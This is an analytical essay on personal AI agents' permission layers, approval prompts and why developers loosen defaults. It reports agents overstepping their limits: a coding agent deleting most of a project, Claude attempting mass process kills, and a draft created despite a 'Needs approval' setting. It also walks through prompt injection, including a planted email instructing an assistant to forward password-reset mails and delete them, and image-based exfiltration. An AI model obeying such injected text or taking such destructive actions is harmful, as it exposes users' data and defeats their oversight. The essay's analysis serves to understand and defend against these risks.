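# How Demand for Unrestricted Personal AI Agents Shapes the Defaults Developers Ship

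## What a personal agent is allowed to do, and who decides

A personal agent is AI software that acts for one person, using that person's files, accounts and devices. While a chatbot gives advice about email, a personal agent can open the mailbox and move messages. By late 2026, familiar examples included OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, once a user has connected them to an email account, and OpenClaw, a free open-source assistant that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Each product has rules about what the agent may do alone and what has to wait for the user. There is a dispute about why developers choose the rules that new users start with. Understanding it requires knowing where in the software the rules sit.

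### From message to action

Suppose a user types "clear out my inbox". The application sends that message to a language model together with a list of tools: search the mail, read a message, move a message to the trash, send a message. The model can only produce text, so it writes a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as a search for newsletters older than a month. The application runs the search and passes the results back. The model then writes another request, perhaps to move forty of those newsletters to the trash, and the loop continues until the model writes an ordinary reply.

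Anthropic's guide for programmers, *How tool use works*, describes this exchange as a contract between application and model, and stresses that the model never runs anything on its own. The permissions that bind an agent are therefore outside the model, in the application, the operating system and the mail provider. A model told "never delete anything from my accountant" may well comply, but the instruction doesn't guarantee it. OpenClaw's developers call such instructions "soft guidance only" and leave hard enforcement to the surrounding software.

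### Four layers of permission

The developer first decides which tools the agent has. If the application offers no tool for sending mail, a model's request to send a message has no effect. Many products group tools into profiles, such as one for messaging only and another that adds files and commands. But a broad tool can let the agent do things that the narrower tools were left out to prevent. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* warns that blocking the file-writing tool does not make an agent read-only if it can still run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), because those can write files too. An agent with a shell can likewise send mail without a "send" tool if the user has set up gog, the OpenClaw project's command-line program for Gmail and other Google services, on that computer.

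An agent may need approval even for actions it is able to take. The developer can require an approval prompt for every action, for some or for none, or can use an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions in the user's place. In Claude's Gmail connection, tools that only read mail run without a prompt by default, while tools that write or delete start on a setting called "Needs approval", according to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*.

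A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an action can reach once it runs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual for its coding agent Codex, separates what the agent can technically do from when it must stop and ask. A sandbox protects the user's laptop but is less help with an inbox. The mail is stored on Google's servers, and an agent that can reach those servers with a valid login can empty the mailbox even from inside a tightly restricted sandbox.

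The remaining layer is the login itself, meaning accounts and credentials. Google lets an application request access to Gmail in graded "scopes". One covers reading only. A broader one, called "modify", covers reading, writing and sending, but not permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. The broadest scope adds that, so an agent clearing a user's inbox could make a deletion mistake that can't be undone. An agent that only moves mail to the trash still needs the "modify" scope, which also lets it send mail, though the job doesn't require that. Sending has to be blocked on another layer. The gog program has a switch that does this, whatever the login permits.

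### Strict on one layer, loose on another

Because the layers are separate, the question of whether an agent is locked down often has no single answer. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026, giving the chatbots access to a Gmail account created for the study. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode showed an approval prompt before every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to turn the prompts off. ChatGPT's agent mode, in which the model operates a web browser on a remote machine, had no permissions to set and opened Gmail without a prompt. The remote browser protects the user's own disk from the agent, but it doesn't prevent the agent from clearing an inbox.

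By default, OpenClaw ignores messages from unknown senders until the owner approves them but, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, runs commands on the owner's computer without asking for approval.

The name of a setting can also mislead, so a product's behavior is better evidence of its default than the label in its menu. Michael and Roesner set Claude's Gmail permission to "Needs approval" and asked for an email draft. Claude created it without asking for approval, and the browser log showed the action marked as needing none. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little harm, and they had asked for one. But the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user who wanted to be asked every time had no way to choose that.

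### Who sets the rules

Michael and Roesner distinguish rules that a developer applies to everyone who uses a product from rules that each user can set. Employers can also set rules for their staff. On business plans, Anthropic lets the account's owners decide whether members may have Claude send mail without asking each time. OpenAI (2026) describes stricter controls on how its own staff run Codex, where administrators set certain requirements that employees cannot override, such as always working inside a sandbox.

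A personal account has no administrator, so its user can change whatever the developer allows. A user who never opens the settings menu keeps the developer's defaults.

A **default** is the setting a new user gets without choosing anything, and an **option** is a setting that someone can switch to. By default, Codex confines edits to the working folder and keeps the network off. It also has a very loose option, a command-line flag with the alias "yolo" that removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. OpenAI labels the flag dangerous and not recommended, and it takes effect only if a user types it. Options can also be stricter than the default. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which restricts outgoing network requests only when it is turned on.

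A **weaker default** is a change to the default, on a named layer, that lets more actions run unreviewed or lets them reach further.

| Layer | What counts as a weaker default | With the inbox agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A new user's agent has more tools | It can send mail as well as read it |
| Approval | Fewer actions wait for any review | Moving mail to the trash no longer triggers a prompt |
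| Sandbox | Actions reach more files, programs or network addresses | It can save attachments anywhere on the disk |
| Accounts and credentials | The usual login carries broader rights | It can delete mail permanently |

"Weaker" describes the restriction and leaves open whether the change was a bad idea. Users may gain more from it than they lose.

Anthropic's launch of Gmail sending in August 2026 shows why it helps to specify which layer a default belongs to. TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* presented the feature as Claude sending email without permission, and reported many worried replies from users. The default became weaker on the tools layer, because a connected Claude could now send email, but it was strict on the approval layer. Anthropic says Claude asks before it sends, answers or forwards each message, except in an "Auto mode".

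Automated reviewers are harder to classify. When a developer has a model review actions instead of the user, the user sees fewer prompts, but the actions are still reviewed. Users are also not always better reviewers. In an Anthropic test with 1,053 paid developers, only 13.6% refused a plainly dangerous command placed among ordinary prompts, while the company's automated reviewer would have blocked 89% of such actions. This switch is therefore best recorded as a change of reviewer. It becomes a weaker default if some actions are no longer reviewed at all, or if the model approves actions that users would actually have stopped.

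### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

An agent's language model receives the owner's request and the emails the agent fetches as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the owner's instructions from anyone else's. **Prompt injection** attacks exploit this by hiding hostile instructions in content the agent reads. Email makes this easy because anyone who knows the address can send the agent text. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a friendly message asking the assistant to forward the owner's password-reset emails to a stranger and then delete them from the inbox.

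Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger who coined the term prompt injection, argued there that the danger comes from a combination of three capabilities:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could have written;
- some way of communicating outwards that could carry the data off.

Stealing data through instructions planted in an email requires an agent that can read private mail, read mail from strangers, and send data out. An agent that cannot send anything out may still follow the planted instructions, but it has no way to deliver the data. An agent that uses the "modify" scope to clear an inbox gets all three abilities from a single login.

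Willison takes little comfort in filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep rewording until something gets through. The more dependable remedy is to remove one of the three capabilities, usually the ability to send data out, because an agent with no private data or no outside content is not much use. Even that is hard to get right. *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison's running collection, describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let agents email the user's own inbox without approval. Somebody had presumably judged that exemption safe, but such a message could include an image hosted on an attacker's server. When the user opened the message, the request for the image could send the attacker links to the user's private files.

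*OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (Palo Alto Networks, 2026) adds persistent memory as a fourth ingredient. An agent with persistent memory can store a hostile instruction from a message and act on it long afterward. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and so has a reason to emphasize the danger, but the mechanism is plausible.

None of this covers ordinary mistakes. An agent can misread "clear out" and delete a tenancy agreement without an attacker being involved. Cutting off outgoing communication doesn't prevent that kind of loss, but approval prompts and recoverable deletion guard against it.

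### The claim and its rivals

The features that make an inbox agent risky are the ones people install it for. It has to read private mail, much of it from strangers, and it is more useful if it can reply. Each prompt also takes back some of the time it was supposed to save. This gives the causal claim its initial appeal: *users who want broad permissions and few interruptions lead developers to ship weaker defaults.*

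Demand for unrestricted agents shapes defaults only if users want looser settings, developers learn of it, and developers respond by loosening the default for new users rather than adding an option for those who asked. The default must also be looser than it would have been without the demand. Complaints that precede a change, and developers who cite them, would support this claim. A product that was loose at release, before it had users, would count against it, unless its makers were anticipating what users would want.

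Developers may ship weaker defaults for at least three other reasons. One is their own taste. People who build agents use them all day, and may ship the settings they like. Staff at Anthropic told Willison that "almost every single person" there uses auto mode, a setting in its coding agent Claude Code in which an automated reviewer replaces most prompts. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default on most plans. OpenClaw's developers call their no-prompt default "intentional UX", a deliberate choice about user experience, which fits taste and demand equally well. The two are hard to distinguish when the developers are themselves heavy users. But if taste were the only cause, we would expect loose settings even where outside users were indifferent or opposed.

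Developers may instead loosen defaults because models have improved. If models make fewer mistakes and resist injection, they need less supervision for the same level of risk, and developers could relax the rules without anyone asking. In July 2026, a firm commissioned by Anthropic made 720 injection attempts against three Anthropic models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that any reviewer could catch a malicious software package disguised as a routine step in running tests. If this explanation is right, defaults should loosen after new models or test results, and stay the same when only the volume of complaints has changed.

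The last rival explanation is that companies have a commercial interest in longer runs. An agent that stops to wait for approval uses no computing that anyone can bill. Even small jobs can use many tokens, the word fragments by which companies meter model use. In a comparison that gog's developers published, simple Gmail, Calendar and Drive tasks took a median of about 38,000 tokens through OpenClaw and about 94,000 through Codex. Automated review adds to the total because, as OpenAI notes, it takes extra model calls. A longer run brings in revenue when the company charges by the token, but it costs the company money when the customer pays a flat monthly subscription. Under a subscription, the company profits by keeping the customer, which brings the commercial explanation very close to user demand.

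## What users say they want, and what they do with approval prompts

Demand can weaken defaults only if there are users who want broad permissions and few interruptions. Surveys and usage data differ on how common these users are. In surveys, most people say an agent should check with them before it acts. Yet people who already use coding agents approve nearly every request, and many turn the requests off. Economists call what people say they want their *stated preference*, and what their behavior implies they want their *revealed preference*. The two can differ because people act against their stated wishes, or because the surveys and the usage data cover different people.

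### What people say

In February 2026 the technology site Android Authority asked its readers whether they would give a large language model full access to their computer. *Survey reveals where most of you draw the line* (Horne, 2026) reported that 43% would refuse for security reasons and another 27% had no interest. One in four would allow it with proper security, and fewer than 4% had no worries.

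The reader poll counted only people who chose to vote. It also appeared near the top of Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026), whose author emailed instructions to an OpenClaw agent on a test machine and got a fake bank statement back. Readers who had just seen that headline were unlikely to be neutral. An early count showed 2,386 votes, but the number of votes doesn't make the sample representative.

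Surveys with better samples had similar results. In June 2026 YouGov asked 1,126 American adults, weighted to match the population, what they would let AI do without human oversight. Only 28% would definitely or probably let it handle their calls and messages and reply for them, and that was among the most popular answers. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) describes a survey of 1,442 Australian adults, half of whom would not let an agent do any of ten common activities without checking first. Only 25% would let it even add items to a shopping list without checking.

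InternetUA's *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a survey of 2,000 British adults by the polling firm Censuswide. In the survey, 34% would give AI no control. Another 27% preferred AI that prepares an action and waits for approval, the most popular arrangement between full control and none, and 23% would let AI do routine tasks alone but keep the important steps for themselves. In a Visa survey covered by Chain Store Age, six in ten American consumers would not let AI spend any amount without approval.

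Some of these surveys come from companies with something to sell, which can skew the results. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,026 Americans by SEON, a fraud-prevention company. Half were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details, even for a purchase they had requested, but 68% reportedly used an AI agent for a personal task every week. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April survey, only 39% of American adults used AI tools of any kind that often. SEON's usage figure is therefore harder to believe than its discomfort figure. Its respondents may have counted ordinary chatbots as agents, or they may have been unusually keen on AI.

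### What users of a coding agent do

The most detailed behavioral data come from Claude Code, a coding agent that edits files and runs shell commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks. Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer, so it had a reason to make the prompts look bad.

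Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for the shell, a setting that lets certain commands run without approval. A narrow rule might cover only the command that lists files, but 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so letting Python run freely permits almost anything the shell could do. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

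Sixty-two percent of users had at some point used "bypass permissions", Claude Code's no-approval mode, or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Twenty-five percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

These numbers are easy to overinterpret. The 62% combines a very loose setting with a click that may have silenced prompts for only one harmless command. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a few people who run many sessions have a large effect on it. Some of those sessions may have run inside a sandbox or on a disposable machine, where skipping the prompts carries little risk.

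The 97% approval rate among Claude Code users does not, on its own, show how carefully they review prompts. If one prompt in a hundred deserved a refusal, a user who reviewed every prompt perfectly would approve 99% of them, more than the average user does. A high approval rate could come from blind clicking or from careful review of an agent that mostly behaves well.

The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users don't approve everything. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as wanting a different approach or having explained the task badly, and a single command gives them less to disagree with. The rate shows that users pay attention when a decision concerns their goals, but not whether they would notice a dangerous command.

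### How much of the gap comes from sampling

The surveys and the usage data describe very different populations. In YouGov's April survey, 11% of American adults had ever used AI for coding, while 31% never used AI tools. The people who run Claude Code from a command line are a small part of that 11%.

People who use AI more are also much more willing to delegate to it. In the June survey, YouGov found that 52% of people who used AI at least daily would let it negotiate the price of a major purchase without oversight, compared with 28% of all respondents and 8% of people who never used it. Because usage data exclude people who never use AI, a good part of the gap between surveys and usage data would appear even if everyone behaved exactly as they said.

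The survey can't show whether using AI makes people keener on it or whether people who were already keen are more likely to use it. If experience makes people comfortable, those who refuse today may want looser settings after a few months with an agent. If agents merely attract people who were already comfortable, the pressure for looser settings comes from a minority and could weaken as more cautious people start using them.

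Worry about privacy hardly varies with AI use. Pew Research Center's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (2026) reports that 71% of American adults hold this view. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 69% of heavy users and 68% of non-users expected AI to harm privacy and data security over the next ten years, though non-users were more likely to expect a *very* negative effect (51% to 39%). Heavy users still seem to hand over more control while expecting much the same kind of harm, so a developer who tried to predict people's settings from their worries would get them wrong.

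A similar gap appears among people who do use coding agents, so sampling doesn't fully explain it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, and only 20.6% said they approve by default. Majorities also said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information (58.9%) or root access, which means full administrative control of the computer (56.1%).

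These respondents, many of them from professional contacts and online forums, volunteered for a survey about permissions, so they probably care more about permissions than most people do. But Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yan that avoids the problem of comparing different people. In it, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. When they could set standing rules in advance, they mostly told the agent to ask first. Yet participants had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached.

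### Planting a dangerous command

Anthropic tested whether people read approval prompts by showing them one they ought to refuse. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but didn't know which behavior was being measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

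The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated reviewer blocked 89%. The table shows how much their decisions overlapped. Anthropic counted the cases where the two disagreed, and the other cells are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
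| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

In the row of commands that the reviewer allowed, the testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous ones. Using people as a backup to the reviewer would have added very little protection in this setting.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading after many prompts. Part of the drop could have other causes, since people who get through 50 prompts may be the ones who click fastest, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous commands at random. Fatigue also can't explain why testers who had seen few prompts still approved more than four in five of the dangerous commands.

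The main reason for caution is that the task was artificial. The testers had none of their own files at stake, and someone paid to finish a coding exercise in a throwaway environment may reasonably approve a destructive command. But people who know that someone is watching them often take more care than usual. It is hard to say which effect was larger, so the 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often people would refuse such a command on their own laptops.

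The comparison with the automated reviewer is also incomplete because it counts only missed dangers. A reviewer that blocked every command would score 100% but be useless, so a full comparison would also need to include how often the reviewer blocks harmless commands.

Anthropic has some evidence from real work. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users chose their own mode, possibly based on the task, and a model graded the harm, so these figures can't confirm the size of the difference. They do make it less likely that the experiment's result was due only to its setting.

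### When files are lost

Accounts of actual damage show how weak review can contribute to it. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Most came from issue trackers, where users report software problems. They confirmed harm in 158 of the reports; the rest described demonstrated attacks or flaws that had not yet hurt anyone.

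Inadequate user review was a cause in 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, users had let actions run without approval. In 31, they saw a prompt, but it contained too little information. A few reports fall into both groups. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, a common way to install a package, looks routine, but a user who approves it authorizes whatever code the file contains.

In one case, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file, and Codex requested approval for a dense line of shell code containing several commands. Besides the ordinary "yes", the prompt offered an option not to ask again for the editing command. Someone who chooses that option to dismiss an unreadable prompt also gives up later prompts about other files. This makes the "don't ask again" clicks in Anthropic's data harder to interpret as considered choices.

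Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. Public reports are better evidence of which settings people had than of why they chose them, but some cases are suggestive. One user of the coding tool Cursor wanted the agent to clean up duplicate files and switched off delete protection, a setting that also covered every later job. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

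Failures of the surrounding software contributed to 218 reports, more than careless users did. The model's mistakes contributed to 168, and many reports fell into more than one category.

The reports also can't show how risky it is to skip prompts, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. The 80 cases of automatic approval are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. This doesn't show that bypass mode is no more dangerous than the alternative, since the reports cover 13 products over two years and the 25% covers only Claude Code.

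### Fatigue, deadlines or trust

Salerno and colleagues argue that software that learns from past approvals should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure. By this argument, a developer should not assume that a user who approves the same kind of request fifty times would like it to happen automatically, even though that inference might seem reasonable.

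Their interviews make the argument plausible. One practitioner complained that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said they had three hours to deliver something and decided to read nothing. In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The researchers suspect the true figure is higher, since few people like to admit this.

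But some of the same evidence points to a real preference. Fifty-seven percent of respondents were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor from experience or reputation, and 31.8% watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. A person who stops reading prompts because the last fifty requests were fine has made a judgment, though perhaps a hasty one. It is impossible to tell from the click alone whether someone approved a request out of trust, boredom or time pressure.

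So approval records can't settle what users want. Developers would learn more by offering users another way to get fewer prompts and seeing whether they use it.

### The precedent of Windows Vista

Microsoft faced much the same problem almost twenty years earlier. On older versions of Windows, most home users worked from administrator accounts, so any program they started could change the whole system. Windows Vista, which reached consumers in January 2007, introduced User Account Control, which ran programs with ordinary rights by default. When a program needed more, Windows dimmed the screen and prompted the user for consent.

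Users complained loudly about the approval prompts in Windows Vista. Apple ran a television advertisement in which a bodyguard interrupted a man playing a PC to ask "cancel or allow?" after every remark. David Cross, a Microsoft manager, told a security conference in 2008 that the company had built the feature to annoy users, so that software makers would stop writing programs that needed administrator rights.

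In October 2008 Ben Fathi, a Microsoft vice president, published usage data on the company's *Engineering Windows 7* blog. Users had approved 89% of the prompts in the original Vista and 91% after its first major update. Fathi worried that they were answering out of habit. In one laboratory study, only 13% of participants could explain specifically why they were seeing the prompt. Cross's strategy had partly worked, though, because the share of sessions with at least one prompt had fallen from 50% to 33%.

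Windows 7 shipped in 2009 with a weaker default on the approval layer. It still prompted users when a program tried to change the system, but usually no longer did so when they changed Windows settings themselves. Users could restore the old, stricter behavior with a slider.

It also let malicious scripts switch off User Account Control without a prompt, because the level of protection was a Windows setting. While Windows 7 was still in testing, the bloggers Long Zheng and Rafael Rivera showed that a script could do this by imitating a user's keystrokes. Microsoft at first defended the design, but after more complaints it made changes to that setting require consent.

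This sequence fits the causal claim well. Users complained, Microsoft measured their behavior, and it cited both when it loosened the default for everyone. But protests over the keystroke flaw made Microsoft tighten the new default, so user pressure worked in both directions within a few months. Microsoft kept User Account Control on and tried to ask less often, rather than treating an approval rate of about 90% as a wish to have no protection.

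Research on phones suggests that too many prompts are only part of the problem. In *Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied the screen that Android then showed before installing an app. It listed everything the app could access, and users had to accept the whole list or not install the app. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what certain permissions meant.

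Android showed that screen once per installation, far less often than a coding agent asks for approval, yet most people still ignored it. Together with the poor performance of Anthropic's testers early in their sessions, this suggests that cutting the number of prompts would help less than hoped. People also need to understand what they are being asked to approve and to have a practical alternative to saying yes.

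### Three wants that look alike

Complaints about approval prompts, use of no-approval modes and enthusiasm for capable agents are signs of at least three different wants, though people often treat them as a single demand for "unrestricted" AI. A developer could satisfy some of these wants without satisfying the others.

**Wide access** means that the agent's tools, sandbox and accounts let it reach more, such as the mailbox, the calendar and files outside one folder. Someone can want wide access and still want a prompt before every message goes out. The one in four Android Authority readers who would allow full computer access with proper security seem to want something like this combination. So do the Britons who prefer an agent that prepares an action and waits, since an agent can't draft a useful reply to an email it has no permission to read.

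**Few interruptions** means that the agent rarely stops to ask for approval. It concerns the approval layer and is compatible with quite narrow access. One respondent to Salerno and colleagues' survey wanted agents confined to selected folders and tools so as not to have to pay attention all the time. In the same survey, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 56.1% wanted finer controls over what agents can do. Much of the anger at Vista was also about interruptions.

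**No limits at all** means that nothing is off-limits to the agent and nothing blocks its actions. Very few people ask for this. Fewer than 4% of the Android Authority voters had no worries about full access. The highest figure comes from Visa's survey, in which 27% of consumers were comfortable with AI spending money autonomously and without limits, according to Chain Store Age, but being comfortable with this is not the same as wanting it. Even practitioners who give blanket approval often make exceptions. Some of those interviewed by Salerno and colleagues kept credentials or sensitive code out of the agent's reach.

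The three are hard to distinguish in usage data because products often bundle them. A user who turns on the "yolo" option in Codex only because they are tired of prompts also loses the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues describe the same thing happening in stages: a command fails inside the sandbox, the software asks whether to run it outside, and after enough of these requests the user turns the sandbox off. Revealed preference only shows which of the available options people chose. Many people will accept an agent with no limits if that is the only way to get few interruptions.

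There is a little evidence of what happens when a product reduces prompts but keeps limits. Anthropic reports that engineers at the payroll company Gusto were so tired of prompts that some were moving towards bypassing permission checks entirely, and that the company adopted the automated reviewer to stop this. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May 2026 have included an action that the reviewer refused. This is a vendor's account of a satisfied customer, and the company chose the reviewer for its engineers. Still, the case matters for the causal claim because a developer who counted the bypass sessions and concluded that users wanted no limits would remove protections that many of them had never objected to.

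## How demand reaches developers, and when a looser default pays

Developers infer what users want from approval counts, bug reports, cancellations and their own habits, each of which gives some people more weight than others. Even a developer who is sure that users want fewer interruptions still has to decide whether a looser default is worth shipping, and that depends heavily on who bears the losses when an agent does damage.

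### Whose wishes reach the developer

A company that runs an agent as a service can count approvals, sessions and settings changes, and this data can reveal a trend early. In June 2026, Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code's command-line users with an allow-rule for the shell was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

But many of these counts measure prompts or sessions, which over-represents heavy users. If ten people each run ten sessions a day and ninety people each run one, the ten heavy users account for 100 of the 190 sessions, or 53%. The data also leave out people who never installed the agent because they thought it was dangerous.

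A project whose software runs on people's own computers may collect no usage data, in which case it relies on bug reports and support requests. These over-represent people with the skill and patience to write them. Tizard, Rietz and Blincoe (2020), in *Voice of the Users*, warn that only some users give feedback online, so developers who treat that feedback as representing all users may build for the wrong people. Superbloom's *Feedback and Knowing your Users* describes open-source projects as often getting feedback from engaged users who already know the software well.

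How often a problem occurs also affects what people report. An approval prompt annoys the same person every day, while a lost folder may produce one angry report, and a user who never notices that the agent leaked a file reports nothing. Strict settings also create support work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Still, people file bug reports about damage as well as friction, as the lost-file cases that Zhong and colleagues collected show.

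In open-source software, a dissatisfied user can also copy the code, change it and publish a separate version, called a fork. Forks over-represent people who can program and who care enough to maintain their own version. They are a weak signal about defaults, because someone who dislikes a default can usually change the setting. A fork makes more sense when the developer has removed the loose option. The threat of a fork therefore limits what an open-source project can forbid more than it limits the project's choice of defaults.

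Users of commercial products can switch to a rival instead. Switching over-represents people who can leave easily, such as individuals on monthly plans, and under-represents employees whose company chose the tool. It also gives more influence to users who are close to leaving. If cautious users would stay under either default but impatient ones are about to cancel, a developer worried about losing customers will listen to the impatient ones, even if there are few of them.

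Reviews and demonstrations give too much weight to first impressions. If an agent shows forty prompts a day and causes one serious loss every 2,000 days on average, a journalist who tests it for two weeks will see 560 prompts but has only about a 0.7% chance of seeing a loss. Videos of an agent also look better when no prompts interrupt it. Demonstrations by security researchers have the opposite effect, because they deliberately trigger the rare failures that an ordinary reviewer would miss.

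Demand reaches developers most directly through their own use of the software. The open-source users who responded to a survey in *User Collaboration in Open Source Software Development* (2004) were very experienced software developers. When such people contribute code, their preferences can shape the default without anyone having to complain. They can also recognize a strange command or recover a deleted file more easily than a beginner can, so a confirmation prompt is less useful to them.

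Heavy use inside a company can also expose its staff to failures. At Anthropic, Claude once tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of programs on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training jobs. An automated reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

Most of these channels favor people who use agents often and know them well. People who never use the agent but whose messages are in a user's mailbox have no regular channel, short of a public complaint or a lawsuit.

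### The developer's side of the bargain

A simple model shows when a developer gains from acting on what it learns. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Loosening a default pays when

**m·ΔN > s·Δ(N·H)**

- N is the number of users, and ΔN is how many more the looser default brings in or keeps.
- m is the developer's gain per user. This may be money or, for a free project, attention and contributors.
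- H is the expected harm per user, including harm to other people.
- s is the share of that harm that the developer bears.

Suppose an agent has 100,000 users and, per user, earns its developer $20 a year and causes expected harm of $50 a year. A looser default brings in 10,000 more users and raises the expected harm to $80 per user. The developer gains $200,000 a year. Total expected harm rises from $5 million to $8.8 million, and existing users account for $3 million of the increase. Loosening the default pays if the developer bears less than about 5.3% of the $3.8 million increase.

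The inequality predicts what a self-interested developer would do. It doesn't show whether loosening is good overall, because it leaves out the time users save, which may outweigh the added harm.

For free software, s is close to zero. Standard open-source licenses supply the code "as is" and disclaim liability for damage, so a user who loses files can't expect compensation from the volunteers who chose the default. Whether the disclaimer binds outsiders who never accepted the license depends on liability law. The volunteers may still have to fix the problem and face criticism. But their gain per user may also be small, since nobody is paying. When both sides of the inequality are close to zero, the incentives are weak, and the developers' own taste can easily determine the default.

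In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that security tends to fail when the party able to protect a system is not the one who suffers from its failure. His example was disputed withdrawals from cash machines. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually faced epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. In the model's terms, the American rule gave banks a higher s.

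Anderson also explained why m·ΔN can be especially large for a new product. When each additional user makes a product more valuable to the others, an early lead can become permanent, so it is rational to ship quickly and fix security later. It isn't clear how strongly this applies to personal agents. A mail assistant doesn't become more useful when other people use one, but a popular agent may attract more people to write add-ons for it.

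Password rules provide some evidence that competition for users weakens security requirements. *Where Do Security Policies Come From?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) compared the minimum password requirements of 75 websites, measuring strictness in bits. The median was 19.9 bits for .com sites (equivalent to allowing six digits), 31 for banks and brokerages, and 47.6 for .gov sites (equivalent to requiring eight characters with capitals, lower-case letters and digits). Rules were looser at sites that carried advertising, bought sponsored links or had users who could go elsewhere. Sites with more users, more valuable accounts or more frequent attacks did not have stricter rules.

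This is a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that universities and government sites may have been following official guidelines. But the model would predict it if commercial sites lost something each time a user gave up on logging in.

Florêncio and Herley argued that a long password adds little if a site locks an account after a few wrong guesses, and that much of the extra strictness at non-commercial sites was therefore wasted effort. PayPal had relatively weak rules even though it was one of the most attacked sites. Competition can therefore remove a visible nuisance without adding much harm if the company has other protections that users rarely notice. An agent developer who replaces prompts with a good automated reviewer would similarly keep ΔN while limiting the rise in H.

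### A user's daily sum

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that ignoring security advice is often rational for users, because following it takes everyone effort every day while only a few become victims. If an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses ten hours, advice that prevents it is worth following only if it takes each user no more than 0.98 seconds a day.

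The same reasoning applies to approval prompts. Suppose an agent shows forty a day, a modest figure given that Anthropic writes of "dozens or hundreds" of such decisions daily. If each takes ten seconds and the user's time is worth $40 an hour, the prompts cost $4.44 a day. Suppose also that the agent would cause the user a $5,000 loss once in 2,000 days, an average of $2.50 a day. A user who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, saves $0.34 a day by reading the prompts. To break even, that user would have to spend less than a second on each prompt.

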